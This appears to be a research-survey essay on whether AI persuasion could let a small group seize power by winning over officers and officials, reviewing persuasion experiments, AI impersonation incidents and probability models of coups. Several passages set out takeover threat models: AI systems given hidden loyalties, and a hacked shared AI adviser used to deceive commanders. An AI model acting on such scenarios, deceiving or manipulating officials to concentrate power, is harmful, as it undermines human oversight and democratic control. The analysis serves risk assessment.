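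In another test, the researchers gave the councillors one, three or five sets of figures that all pointed the same way. When the figures showed the private provider doing better, the gap in accuracy between its political supporters and opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points as the evidence increased, because supporters became more accurate and opponents hardly changed. The result was less certain when the public provider did better, but more evidence did not win over the people who disliked the conclusion in either case.

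Asking politicians to think harder may not help either. Two scholars of public administration, Christensen and Moynihan, required Danish politicians and members of the public to justify their reading of such figures. This made the public less biased, but the politicians relied even more on their existing attitudes. Christensen and Moynihan suspect that the job is responsible, since politicians spend much of their working lives defending positions they have already taken. They doubt that the people who enter politics are just unusually stubborn, because citizens with a strong interest in politics benefited most from having to justify themselves.

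### From a reminder letter to a betrayal

An officer can find an argument convincing and still not act on it. He may be shot if he wrongly believes that his ruler is about to fall, while a mayor who wrongly believes that reminder letters work only wastes some postage. Suppose the officer thinks the challenger has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and then hears a good argument that the true figure is 90. If he moved a third of the way towards that figure, as the mayors did, he would put the chance at about 63 per cent. In the earlier example of an officer considering defection, even one who trusted the challenger's promise completely needed more than 73 per cent. The mayors' third is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much weight officers give to such claims.

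The effect of family on political decisions is easier to observe. In *No Kin In The Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) examined how members of the US Congress voted on conscription during the four twentieth-century wars in which the country drafted soldiers. They found that legislators with sons of draft age were less likely to support conscription than those with daughters of the same age. Support was also about 19 percentage points higher among legislators whose sons were just above the upper age limit for the draft than among those whose sons were just below it.

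Self-interest explains these legislators' votes better than the idea that having a son at risk might have taught them more about the harm war does to everyone. A father would not forget that knowledge when his son passed the age limit, yet support for conscription recovered at that point. All of these men had access to much the same debates and briefings, and a change in whether their own sons could be drafted apparently shifted votes that the arguments had not.

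An officer who defects breaks an oath and puts family, career and life at risk. In June 2025 Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso surveyed 818 active-duty American troops about illegal orders, and only 9 per cent said they would obey any order. The troops answered a questionnaire in private, without facing these risks, so their answers may not show what they would do in practice. Refusing an unlawful order also differs from joining a challenger, because the law requires the refusal, while officers may see the defection as treason.

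Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser reported in 2017 that, in experiments, security professionals, including military officers, were less willing to support risky action when they saw probabilities as numbers instead of words, and more inclined to gather more information first. This is a reason to doubt that a more precise argument will always push an officer to take a risk. Paul Lushenko has surveyed American officers about how far they trust AI-enabled weapons, but not about whether AI could persuade them. No published experiment seems to have tested whether argument, from a person or from AI, can lead a serving officer to abandon a superior, and a realistic one would be hard to justify ethically.

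### Getting an official's attention

A defence minister is harder to reach than the Brazilian mayors, who only had to walk into a conference room to hear the evidence. His staff decide which messages he sees, and intelligence reaches him through classified channels after analysts have considered its source. Americans with security clearances have to report certain contacts with foreigners, including unofficial contact with anyone they suspect of working for a foreign intelligence service. Even when a claim reaches the minister, advisers who want different policies have good reason to point out its faults.

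Officials also ignore much of what they could easily read. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found in a field experiment that most American state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought. In the version he later published with Ethan Porter, 2,346 legislators received an invitation to look up their own constituents' opinions online. Only 11 per cent did so, and they were no better afterwards at judging those opinions. An unsolicited argument from a stranger would probably do worse than this free information about the voters who decide whether legislators keep their seats.

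A large staff does not ensure that elites understand the people around them either. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) uses seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. If elites can misjudge public opinion for twenty years despite published polls, they can surely misjudge what their colleagues privately think, which matters more in a coordination problem.

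Filters can also let falsehoods through, particularly welcome ones. An Iraqi exile codenamed "Curveball" told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He had made this up, and some officials doubted him. The claim still passed through official channels to Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, who presented it to the UN Security Council in February 2003. But the Bush administration was already preparing for war, so the claim served more to justify the war than to persuade the administration to fight it.

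Officials sometimes use commercial messaging apps for government business, where they can receive messages that no assistant or security officer has checked. In March 2025, senior members of the Trump administration discussed air strikes on Yemen in a Signal group chat and accidentally included the editor of *The Atlantic*.

### The false Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 someone posing as the American secretary of state opened a Signal account under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and contacted at least five people. According to a State Department cable that *The Washington Post* obtained, they were three foreign ministers, a U.S. governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style, and left voice messages for at least two of them. Nobody has publicly identified the culprit.

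The impostor had little trouble reaching people whom most lobbyists would struggle to meet. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. According to the cable, the aim was probably to gain access to information or accounts. To succeed, the impostor had to convince the recipients that Rubio was writing to them, but did not have to change their views on any policy. The case is therefore evidence that AI can help a stranger reach officials, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI can persuade them.

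A more convincing impostor had got further the year before. In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, who then chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. The caller then started asking politically loaded questions, including whether Cardin supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin became suspicious and ended the call, and the authorities soon began investigating. The deception worked until the caller tried to use it to question a senator who knew roughly what a foreign minister would ask. Senators also have staff who can call the embassy.

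An impostor can exploit an existing relationship, for example by sending an order that seems to come from a superior. The deception might last only until the recipient checks, but in a coup there may be no time to check. If such tricks become widely known, officials may also distrust genuine messages, including sincere offers.

### When the official asks first

Officials who consult a chatbot choose when to ask and what to ask about, and they get the answer directly rather than through an aide. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. After critics objected, his spokesman said Kristersson did not enter sensitive information.

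In 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. A minister might once have asked a junior adviser these questions. The records don't show whether the answers changed any decision.

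Officers use AI chatbots too. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, then the senior US Army commander in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close lately". He said he was exploring how AI could help with decisions that affected his soldiers and their readiness. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gave about three million military and civilian personnel access to a version of Google's Gemini. Access alone does not show how many commanders ask it for advice, or about what.

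Chatbots may have more influence on officials than unsolicited messages do, because an official who asks a question is paying attention and may not have made up his mind. Vivalt and Coville found that people who knew a programme's research well usually changed their views less in response to new results. Officials probably ask chatbots mostly about things they don't know well, so they may be more open to the answers. But an official can word a question to get the answer he wants, as the Danish councillors' treatment of unwelcome figures suggests. His question may also have nothing to do with loyalty to the president, as when a general asks for help with a readiness plan.

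A foreign state could not easily use a chatbot to reach one chosen official. It might try to influence what the models learn, as Vinci believes Russia's Portal Kombat network does, but this would affect everyone who asked a similar question. The company that runs a model has more direct control over its answers, and a government that runs its own version may too. No published study appears to have measured whether a chatbot's advice changed a minister's or a commander's decision. Kyle's questions became public only because a journalist asked for them, and similar records of officers' conversations are unlikely to be released while they still matter.

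## What experiments with AI persuasion have measured, 2023–2026

Researchers have measured AI's influence on ordinary people far more than its influence on officials. In most of their experiments, participants, usually recruited from paid survey sites, rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, read a message or chat with an AI model, and then rate the statement again. A control group reads or chats about something unrelated. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so an effect of 10 points means the people the AI tried to persuade ended up, on average, 10 points closer to its position than the control group.

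### From single messages to debates

The early experiments used short texts. In work first released in 2023, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues gave nearly 5,000 Americans arguments about policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. Texts by OpenAI's early models shifted readers' views by a few points, about as much as texts by ordinary people did. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues used articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia and Iran. About 24 per cent of Americans who had not read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original and 44 per cent of those who read a version by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

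*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 review in which Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. They found that AI was as good as humans at changing attitudes and behaviour but worse at changing intentions. The review appeared too early to provide much evidence about modern chatbots.

Experiments gave mixed results on whether tailoring a message to the reader made it more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew facts about its opponent such as age, education and party, the odds that the opponent agreed with it more afterwards were 81 per cent higher than in a debate between humans. Without those facts, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues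 (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, with 8,587 people, also found no clear gain from tailoring. If there is a small gain, detecting it would take a much larger sample.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Each participant chatted with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average.

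The same model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message. This result contradicts Argyle and colleagues, and it carries more weight because the sample was so large. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then looked for what made some conversations more persuasive than others.

| What changed | Gain in points |
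|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, apparently no larger than the old one | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training. For the third row, the researchers had a second model pick the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so an actor can get a persuasive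 model without using the largest systems. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models.

Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive conditions and estimated that an AI built purely to persuade could shift opinions by about 16 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with it.

### Why facts did more than tailoring

The models followed one of several strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Instructing them to supply facts and evidence worked best, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. Giving a model information about the participant therefore added about as much as one or two extra claims.

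One likely reason is that tailoring helps only if different people need different arguments. On a question such as rail fares or hospital funding, the same little-known fact may persuade many different people. Participants in the untailored conversations could also raise their concerns, and the model could respond to them. The experiment therefore measured how much personal information about the participants added to conversations that were already adapting to them.

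The model also had little information about each participant. It received the participant's initial rating, a written explanation of that rating and, in some versions, nine facts such as age, gender and party. It would not have learned from these whom the participant trusted, what they feared or what they owed.

Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. But it also made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10. A typical participant would therefore have heard about 15 accurate claims instead of seven, and nine or ten inaccurate ones instead of two.

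The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both December papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), he suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones.

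### Voters in three countries

The other December paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in *Nature*, tested whether conversations with AI could change voters' opinions of candidates. Hause Lin and colleagues asked voters to exchange messages with a chatbot that argued for one side. The participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

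| Election | Participants | Shift among voters who favoured the other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris; 1.5 or 2.3 towards Donald Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

Waldron reports a shift towards Trump of 1.51, while the co-author Czarnek gave a figure of 2.3 in an interview with Science in Poland. Either way, the American effects were modest, although the shift towards Harris was about four times that of the campaign advertisements researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that roughly a third of the American effect remained after a month.

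They also describe a test in Massachusetts in which the chatbot discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effect reached double digits. Most Americans had heard years of argument about Trump and probably very little about the psychedelics measure. If people change their minds less on matters they have already thought hard about, a general's loyalty to his president is probably more like the Trump question than the psychedelics one.

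When Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive, which is more direct evidence about the role of facts than a correlation between claims and persuasion. Accuracy was uneven here too, and chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

About one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they said they would vote, according to Rand in The Star's *Studies* (2025). This is a separate measurement from the 10-point shift on the scale, despite the similar numbers, and neither measures actual votes.

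### Whether people act

In April 2026 a British team examined actions as well as opinions in two experiments with 14,779 adults (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). Participants chatted for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. To sign, they had to open another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign.

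In the first experiment, in September 2025, the conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat about something neutral. In the second, in March 2026, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants in the first experiment also received a bonus of between 50p and £4 and could donate any of it. The AI increased the average gift by 8p, or by 12p when the bonus was at least £2. People made slightly more effort at a dull clicking task that raised money for the campaign, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

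How much the conversations changed opinions had little relation to how many signatures they produced. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero.

Giving people information was better than most other strategies at changing attitudes, but no better at getting signatures. In the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies and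 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act.

These correlations compare methods of persuasion, not people, so someone who changes his mind may still be more likely to act. They are also imprecise. With 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. The strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to detect. But the study does undermine the common assumption that the method that moves opinions most will also move people to act. Nearly all the *Science* paper's findings on size, training, facts and tailoring are based on opinions alone, so tailoring might matter more, or less, when the aim is to get people to act.

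Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already had. A few minutes of encouragement apparently got these supporters to sign a petition they agreed with but had not got round to signing.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

None of this shows whether AI persuades better than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; first released in June) compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were chatting with a human or a machine.

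All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

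| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No human persuader clearly outperformed the AI. The highest of 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

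Speed seems to explain most of the gap between the AI and the debaters. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. They could not tell why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may impress by its length. A long list may also be more likely to contain the one argument that suits the listener, which would give it some of the effect that tailoring is supposed to have.

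In another experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first chatted with an AI, some with one of 18 canvassers, and the rest were a control group. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by 21p. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave were more generous. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, though its staff were not used to doing it by typing. The AI used facts about what a donation achieves, so information can evidently move people to act in some settings.

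The researchers followed up with the participants in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but the AI's small remaining effect on policy views suggests that participants had not merely told the experimenters what they wanted to hear.

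### From an average to one person

An average shift in attitude does not show how likely a particular person is to act. Suppose 100 officers each rate their willingness to abandon the president at 40 out of 100, and each would defect once that rating reached 90, but not before. If a conversation raises every rating by 10 points, nobody defects. If it raises 20 officers' ratings by 50 points and leaves the rest unchanged, 20 defect. The average shift is 10 points in both cases, so an experiment that reports only the average cannot distinguish them. Even individual ratings would not show the rating at which an officer would defect.

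The petition results come closer, because they count people who acted. An increase of 20 percentage points means about 20 more signatures for every 100 conversations. Those signatures can come from anyone, but someone who needs the commander of a particular garrison cannot make up for his refusal by persuading 20 other people.

The 20-point effect was also measured for one particular act, signing a petition. Signing took a few minutes and brought some unwanted email, and the most anyone could give away in these experiments was £4 that the researchers had just given them. An officer who defects may lose his life. No experiment has gradually increased what participants stand to lose to see how quickly the effect shrinks, so there is no sound way to extrapolate from signing a petition to joining a mutiny.

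The finding about existing supporters is more encouraging for a would-be persuader. It suggests that AI may be better at prompting disaffected insiders, who exist in many regimes, to act than at turning loyal ones. But a sympathiser who hasn't signed a petition has usually just not bothered, while a disaffected general may face a coordination or commitment problem that encouragement alone does not solve.

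He can also check what he hears more easily than a survey participant can. In the June experiments, people could barely tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate. In the *Science* experiments, the most persuasive conditions averaged 22 claims, of which about 30 per cent were inaccurate. A minister's staff who checked five of those at random would have a more than 80 per cent chance of finding at least one inaccurate claim. A single error might not matter to him, but an intelligence service that found several would have reason to stop listening.

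The decay of the effect matters less for a quick operation, because a week of influence is long enough if the vote or coup is tomorrow. Decay is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prepare an insider months ahead, unless repeated conversations sustain the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues list that possibility among the questions still to test.

### Paid strangers in a text window

All the large experiments paid people for their time. In the *Science* study, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations must have interested them somewhat. However, they had signed up for a survey and had nothing else to do then. The researchers think the main obstacle outside the laboratory may be getting people to engage.

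The large studies also took place entirely in writing, which favors AI because it can produce a page in a second. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. People speak at about 150 words a minute, and listeners can't follow a machine speaking much faster than that. AI would therefore probably lose part of its advantage in a spoken conversation. A human envoy may also know the official personally or bring a guarantee from someone who does. No study has yet compared AI with debaters or canvassers working in person.

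Finally, the persuaders and participants were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so the AI's advantage may not hold against someone the listener already trusts. An AI could equally do better once it knew someone well. The weak results for tailoring come from policy questions, where much the same facts matter to everybody. An officer deciding whether to change sides cares about his own deputies, his debts, his family's safety and an old quarrel with another brigade's commander. A machine or an old friend who knew about these things might gain far more than 0.4 points. The conversations in the experiments lasted about ten minutes each, and no experiment followed a correspondence over months.

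## Could AI win power by persuading a few key people?

There are no experiments on serving officers, so the debate over whether AI could win power by persuading a few insiders rests mostly on theory, history and tests with much lower stakes.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a widely read version of the claim in a social media post on 25 October 2023. He wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He thought this might lead to very strange outcomes, but did not say whom AI would persuade, or of what.

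Two years later, Altman was more worried about unintended persuasion. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he imagined the whole world talking to one model that keeps learning from these conversations and subtly convinces people of something. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade". Such accidental influence could change a society, but it wouldn't help someone who needed a particular minister to resign on a particular day.

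### A coup with fewer supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Its central argument is that even dictators have always needed other people, and that AI could replace many of those people. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a loyalty that outsiders fail to detect. A few people could also gain sole access to AI that surpasses the best human experts.

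Such AI would be capable of weapons design, strategic planning and hacking as well as persuasion. Forethought believed in April 2025 that all this would require AI much more advanced than the systems that existed then.

In one scenario, officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all of them at once that the coup already has the army's support. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson used Singh's theory of coups to explain why a minority can win this way. If a tenth of the army joins the coup and the rest cannot tell how many of their colleagues object, there may be no resistance.

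The adviser in this scenario works like a captured radio station, because an officer who knows his colleagues consult the same system can guess that they received the same message. The deception works only if the officers have no quick way to check, so a few telephone calls between commanders might defeat it.

### How much better than people AI could become

In online debates about AI risk, sceptics argue that persuasion has a low ceiling. Nobody can be much better than a competent adult at noughts and crosses, while the best chess players easily beat almost everyone else. The sceptics think politics is closer to noughts and crosses because so much depends on circumstances and luck. Few politicians have risen to power repeatedly under different systems, so those who rise once may just have suited the moment. Good salespeople owe much of their success to finding willing customers and making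 many attempts. People also resist when they notice someone trying to manipulate them. And since humans have always competed at persuasion, there may be less room for improvement than in mathematics.

One reply is that this describes mass messages better than private conversations. A speech to millions has to suit everyone at once, whereas a conversation can respond to one person's habits, worries and inconsistent wishes, and may draw on a great deal of data about them. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. One participant in these debates objected that research shows AI nudging large categories of people, with little evidence that it can get a chosen individual to do a particular thing. The experiments on tailoring found only a small gain, though the models had very little information about each person.

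The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the sceptics' case more precise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, quotes their reason, that such tasks have a high "irreducible error". Part of the outcome is unpredictable however skilled the forecaster is, and people are already close to the limit of what skill can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that people in tests of AI persuasion have little at stake, since they might at most give up a £20 bonus to charity.

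According to the reply, people cannot tell from their own failures how unpredictable the world is. Before DeepMind's AlphaFold, the best methods for predicting protein shapes had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy, and AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent. AI forecasters have already overtaken the median member of the public and, if the trend continues, will match the best human forecasters in 2027. But recruiting an official differs from predicting a protein's shape, because the official may resist.

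On persuasion, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites debates in which GPT-4 outperformed people, and several suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. The suicides are a serious reason to worry about vulnerable users, but it is hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed, and nobody had selected these people to make them do something. The experiments with champion debaters are stronger evidence that trained people have not reached the limit of persuasion, at least in writing. But the participants in those experiments had almost nothing to lose, so the prediction about self-interest remains untested.

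The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the more basic claim that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. If AI becomes far more capable than any person, experiments with today's models may be a poor guide to how persuasive it could be.

Others in the debate think a slight advantage over people would be enough. An AI could talk to many potential allies at once, drop those who fail and wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did. It could also support an ambitious politician who had the charm and contacts it lacked. Opponents argue that power resembles an efficient market, in which any easy way to gain it attracts rivals and provokes resistance. Successful dictators are weak evidence against this view, because for each one who succeeded, many equally determined revolutionaries failed.

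### From argument to power

To win power, even an exceptionally persuasive AI, or a person using one, would have to identify the pivotal people, reach them, change their choices, coordinate them, make them believable promises and hold power afterwards. If each of these six steps had an independent 70 per cent chance of success, the whole attempt would have a 12 per cent chance. If the AI were certain to change people's choices, the overall chance would rise only to 17 per cent. Raising all six steps to 90 per cent would bring it to 53 per cent. The steps aren't really independent, but the arithmetic suggests that AI would have to help with most of them to make a large difference.

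Identifying pivotal people requires prediction, so AI's progress in forecasting could help. But election forecasters can learn from polls and past results, while there is no comparable record of how a particular garrison commander behaves in a coup, and even the commander may not know what he would do.

Davidson also expected AI to learn strategic planning later than persuasion. Training data contain many conversations in which one person convinces another, but fewer clear examples of someone choosing a political plan and then seeing, after a long and complicated series of events, whether it worked. This was a guess about training methods in August 2025, and AI could learn planning in other ways.

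AI has probably already made it easier to reach officials, as the case of the Marco Rubio impersonator suggests. But as AI-written approaches become common, officials have more reason to ignore all approaches. Even an honest envoy may then find it harder to get a hearing, so easier contact could eventually leave recruiters worse off.

Even if an AI persuaded each general separately, each would still need evidence that the others would join, and an AI that had spoken to all of them would be a biased source. Davidson described meetings at which coup leaders told the assembled commanders that everyone had already agreed, and nobody objected. It mattered that each commander could see the others stay silent. AI could fake this kind of evidence, but a general would have good reason to trust a message that might be forged less than a room full of colleagues.

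### Twenty approaches

A simplified example shows how much plotters might gain from being more persuasive. Suppose they approach 20 people and need eight to agree. Each person has a 0.3 chance of agreeing and a 0.05 chance of reporting the approach, which would end the plot. People who agree might still report it, because they are informers or later lose their nerve, and for simplicity their chance of doing so is also 0.05.

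If all these events are independent, the chance that at least eight people agree is about 23 per cent, and the chance that nobody reports the plot is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The plot therefore has about an 8 per cent chance of success.

| Chance that each person agrees | Chance that each person reports | Chance that the plot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 8% |
| 35% | 5% | 14% |
| 60% | 5% | 35% |
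| 30% | 1% | 19% |
| 60% | 1% | 80% |

The second row somewhat supports the idea that a slight advantage matters. Because the plotters need a minimum number of people, raising the chance of persuading each person by five percentage points almost doubles their chance of success, though they still usually fail. When the chance of persuading each person doubles to 60 per cent, exposure becomes the main obstacle. Even if all 20 were certain to agree, the plot would succeed only 36 per cent of the time unless people reported it less often.

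A better persuader might also be reported less often, because someone who sympathizes with its message has less reason to report it. But he may still report it for fear that it is a loyalty test, and greater eloquence does not remove that fear. An unusually well-informed message from a stranger could even increase it.

Real people's choices are also linked. Suppose the country is in crisis half the time, when each person agrees with probability 0.55, and calm the other half, when the probability is only 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but the plot succeeds about 17 per cent of the time, because in a crisis the plotters almost always find eight people. When persuasion is strong, the same link lowers their chances. If the probability is 0.95 in a crisis and 0.25 in calm, the average is 0.6, but success falls from 35 per cent to about 20 per cent. The plotters no longer need a crisis, and a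 calm period can ruin an attempt that would otherwise have found enough people.

People's decisions to report can also be linked. Suppose each of 20 people has a 10 per cent chance of reporting in calm times and no chance in a crisis, and calm and crisis are equally likely. The average chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that nobody reports is 56 per cent, compared with 36 per cent if the decisions were independent. An AI adviser shared by many officers would link their choices in a new way, because a single message could turn them all, though they could also all become suspicious if one lie were discovered.

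With a public, the outcome depends on how many people a campaign reaches as well as how far it shifts them. Suppose a country is split 46 to 54 against a proposal, and a campaign can reach a tenth of the voters, who are divided in the same way. To win, it has to raise support among those voters by more than 40 points, to over 86 per cent. A 10-point shift, about as large as the Canadian and Polish experiments found on their scale of candidate preference, would move the country by only one point. If the campaign could reach everyone, a shift of slightly more than four points would be enough.

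Winning over eight insiders is riskier than persuading four per cent of a nation, even though this comparison makes it look easier. An insider who reports the plot could send the plotter to prison, and the plotter may have only one chance. People who run a public campaign don't face prison because a voter reports an advertisement, and they can try again if they fail. The comparison also assumes that eight people can decide the outcome, which is sometimes true in some governments and hardly ever true in others.

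### A better argument and the same promise

Persuasion alone cannot solve a commitment problem, because it does not change the challenger's later incentives to keep his promises. AI might convince an officer to trust such a promise, but that trust would not make the officer any safer.

An officer who knows that a persuader can make insincere offers convincing should learn less from a convincing message. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that an offer is sincere. A human recruiter makes a convincing case 80 per cent of the time when the offer is sincere and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. If the officer hears a convincing case from this recruiter, he can reasonably raise his estimate to 75 per cent. If an AI makes a convincing case 95 per cent of the time whether or not the offer is sincere, he learns nothing from it and should stay at 60 per cent. A very skilled persuader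 could therefore be less useful to honest recruiters, as long as the listener knows about the skill and allows for it.

A false message that other commanders have joined a coup may still win over an officer if he believes it until the evening of the coup. This avoids the commitment problem only because he acts before he learns the truth. If he discovers the lie while he still controls his troops, he can turn back.

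A defector is better protected by a guarantee that he can check and the recruiter can't undo. In principle, both sides could inspect an AI system and then have it carry out their bargain automatically. But the winner would probably control the computers and could switch the system off or retrain it. Forethought warns that even professional auditors may find hidden loyalties in an AI system very hard to detect, so an officer deciding overnight could hardly rely on his own inspection.

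Promises are harder still to believe when the challenger's power is growing. Suppose control of the state is worth 10, and three commanders together have a 70 per cent chance of stopping a challenger today. They would lose 2 in the fighting, so fighting is worth 5 to them. The challenger promises them 6 next year, but by then its automated forces will have reduced their chance to 20 per cent. Fighting will then be worth nothing, and the challenger will no longer have a reason to keep its promise. If the commanders foresee this, they should fight now unless the challenger can give them more than 5 immediately.

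A single officer may reason differently. If he thinks the other two will not fight, the challenger's growing strength is a reason to join early, while the challenger will still reward his help. A growing challenger can therefore provoke either united resistance or a rush to join it, depending on whether the officers trust one another. Persuasion might then matter a great deal, particularly if it convinces each officer that the others have already given up.

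### When machines replace soldiers

Forethought points out that after a coup, a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI systems. He would then need no more defectors, so he would have little reason to keep his promises to those who had already defected.

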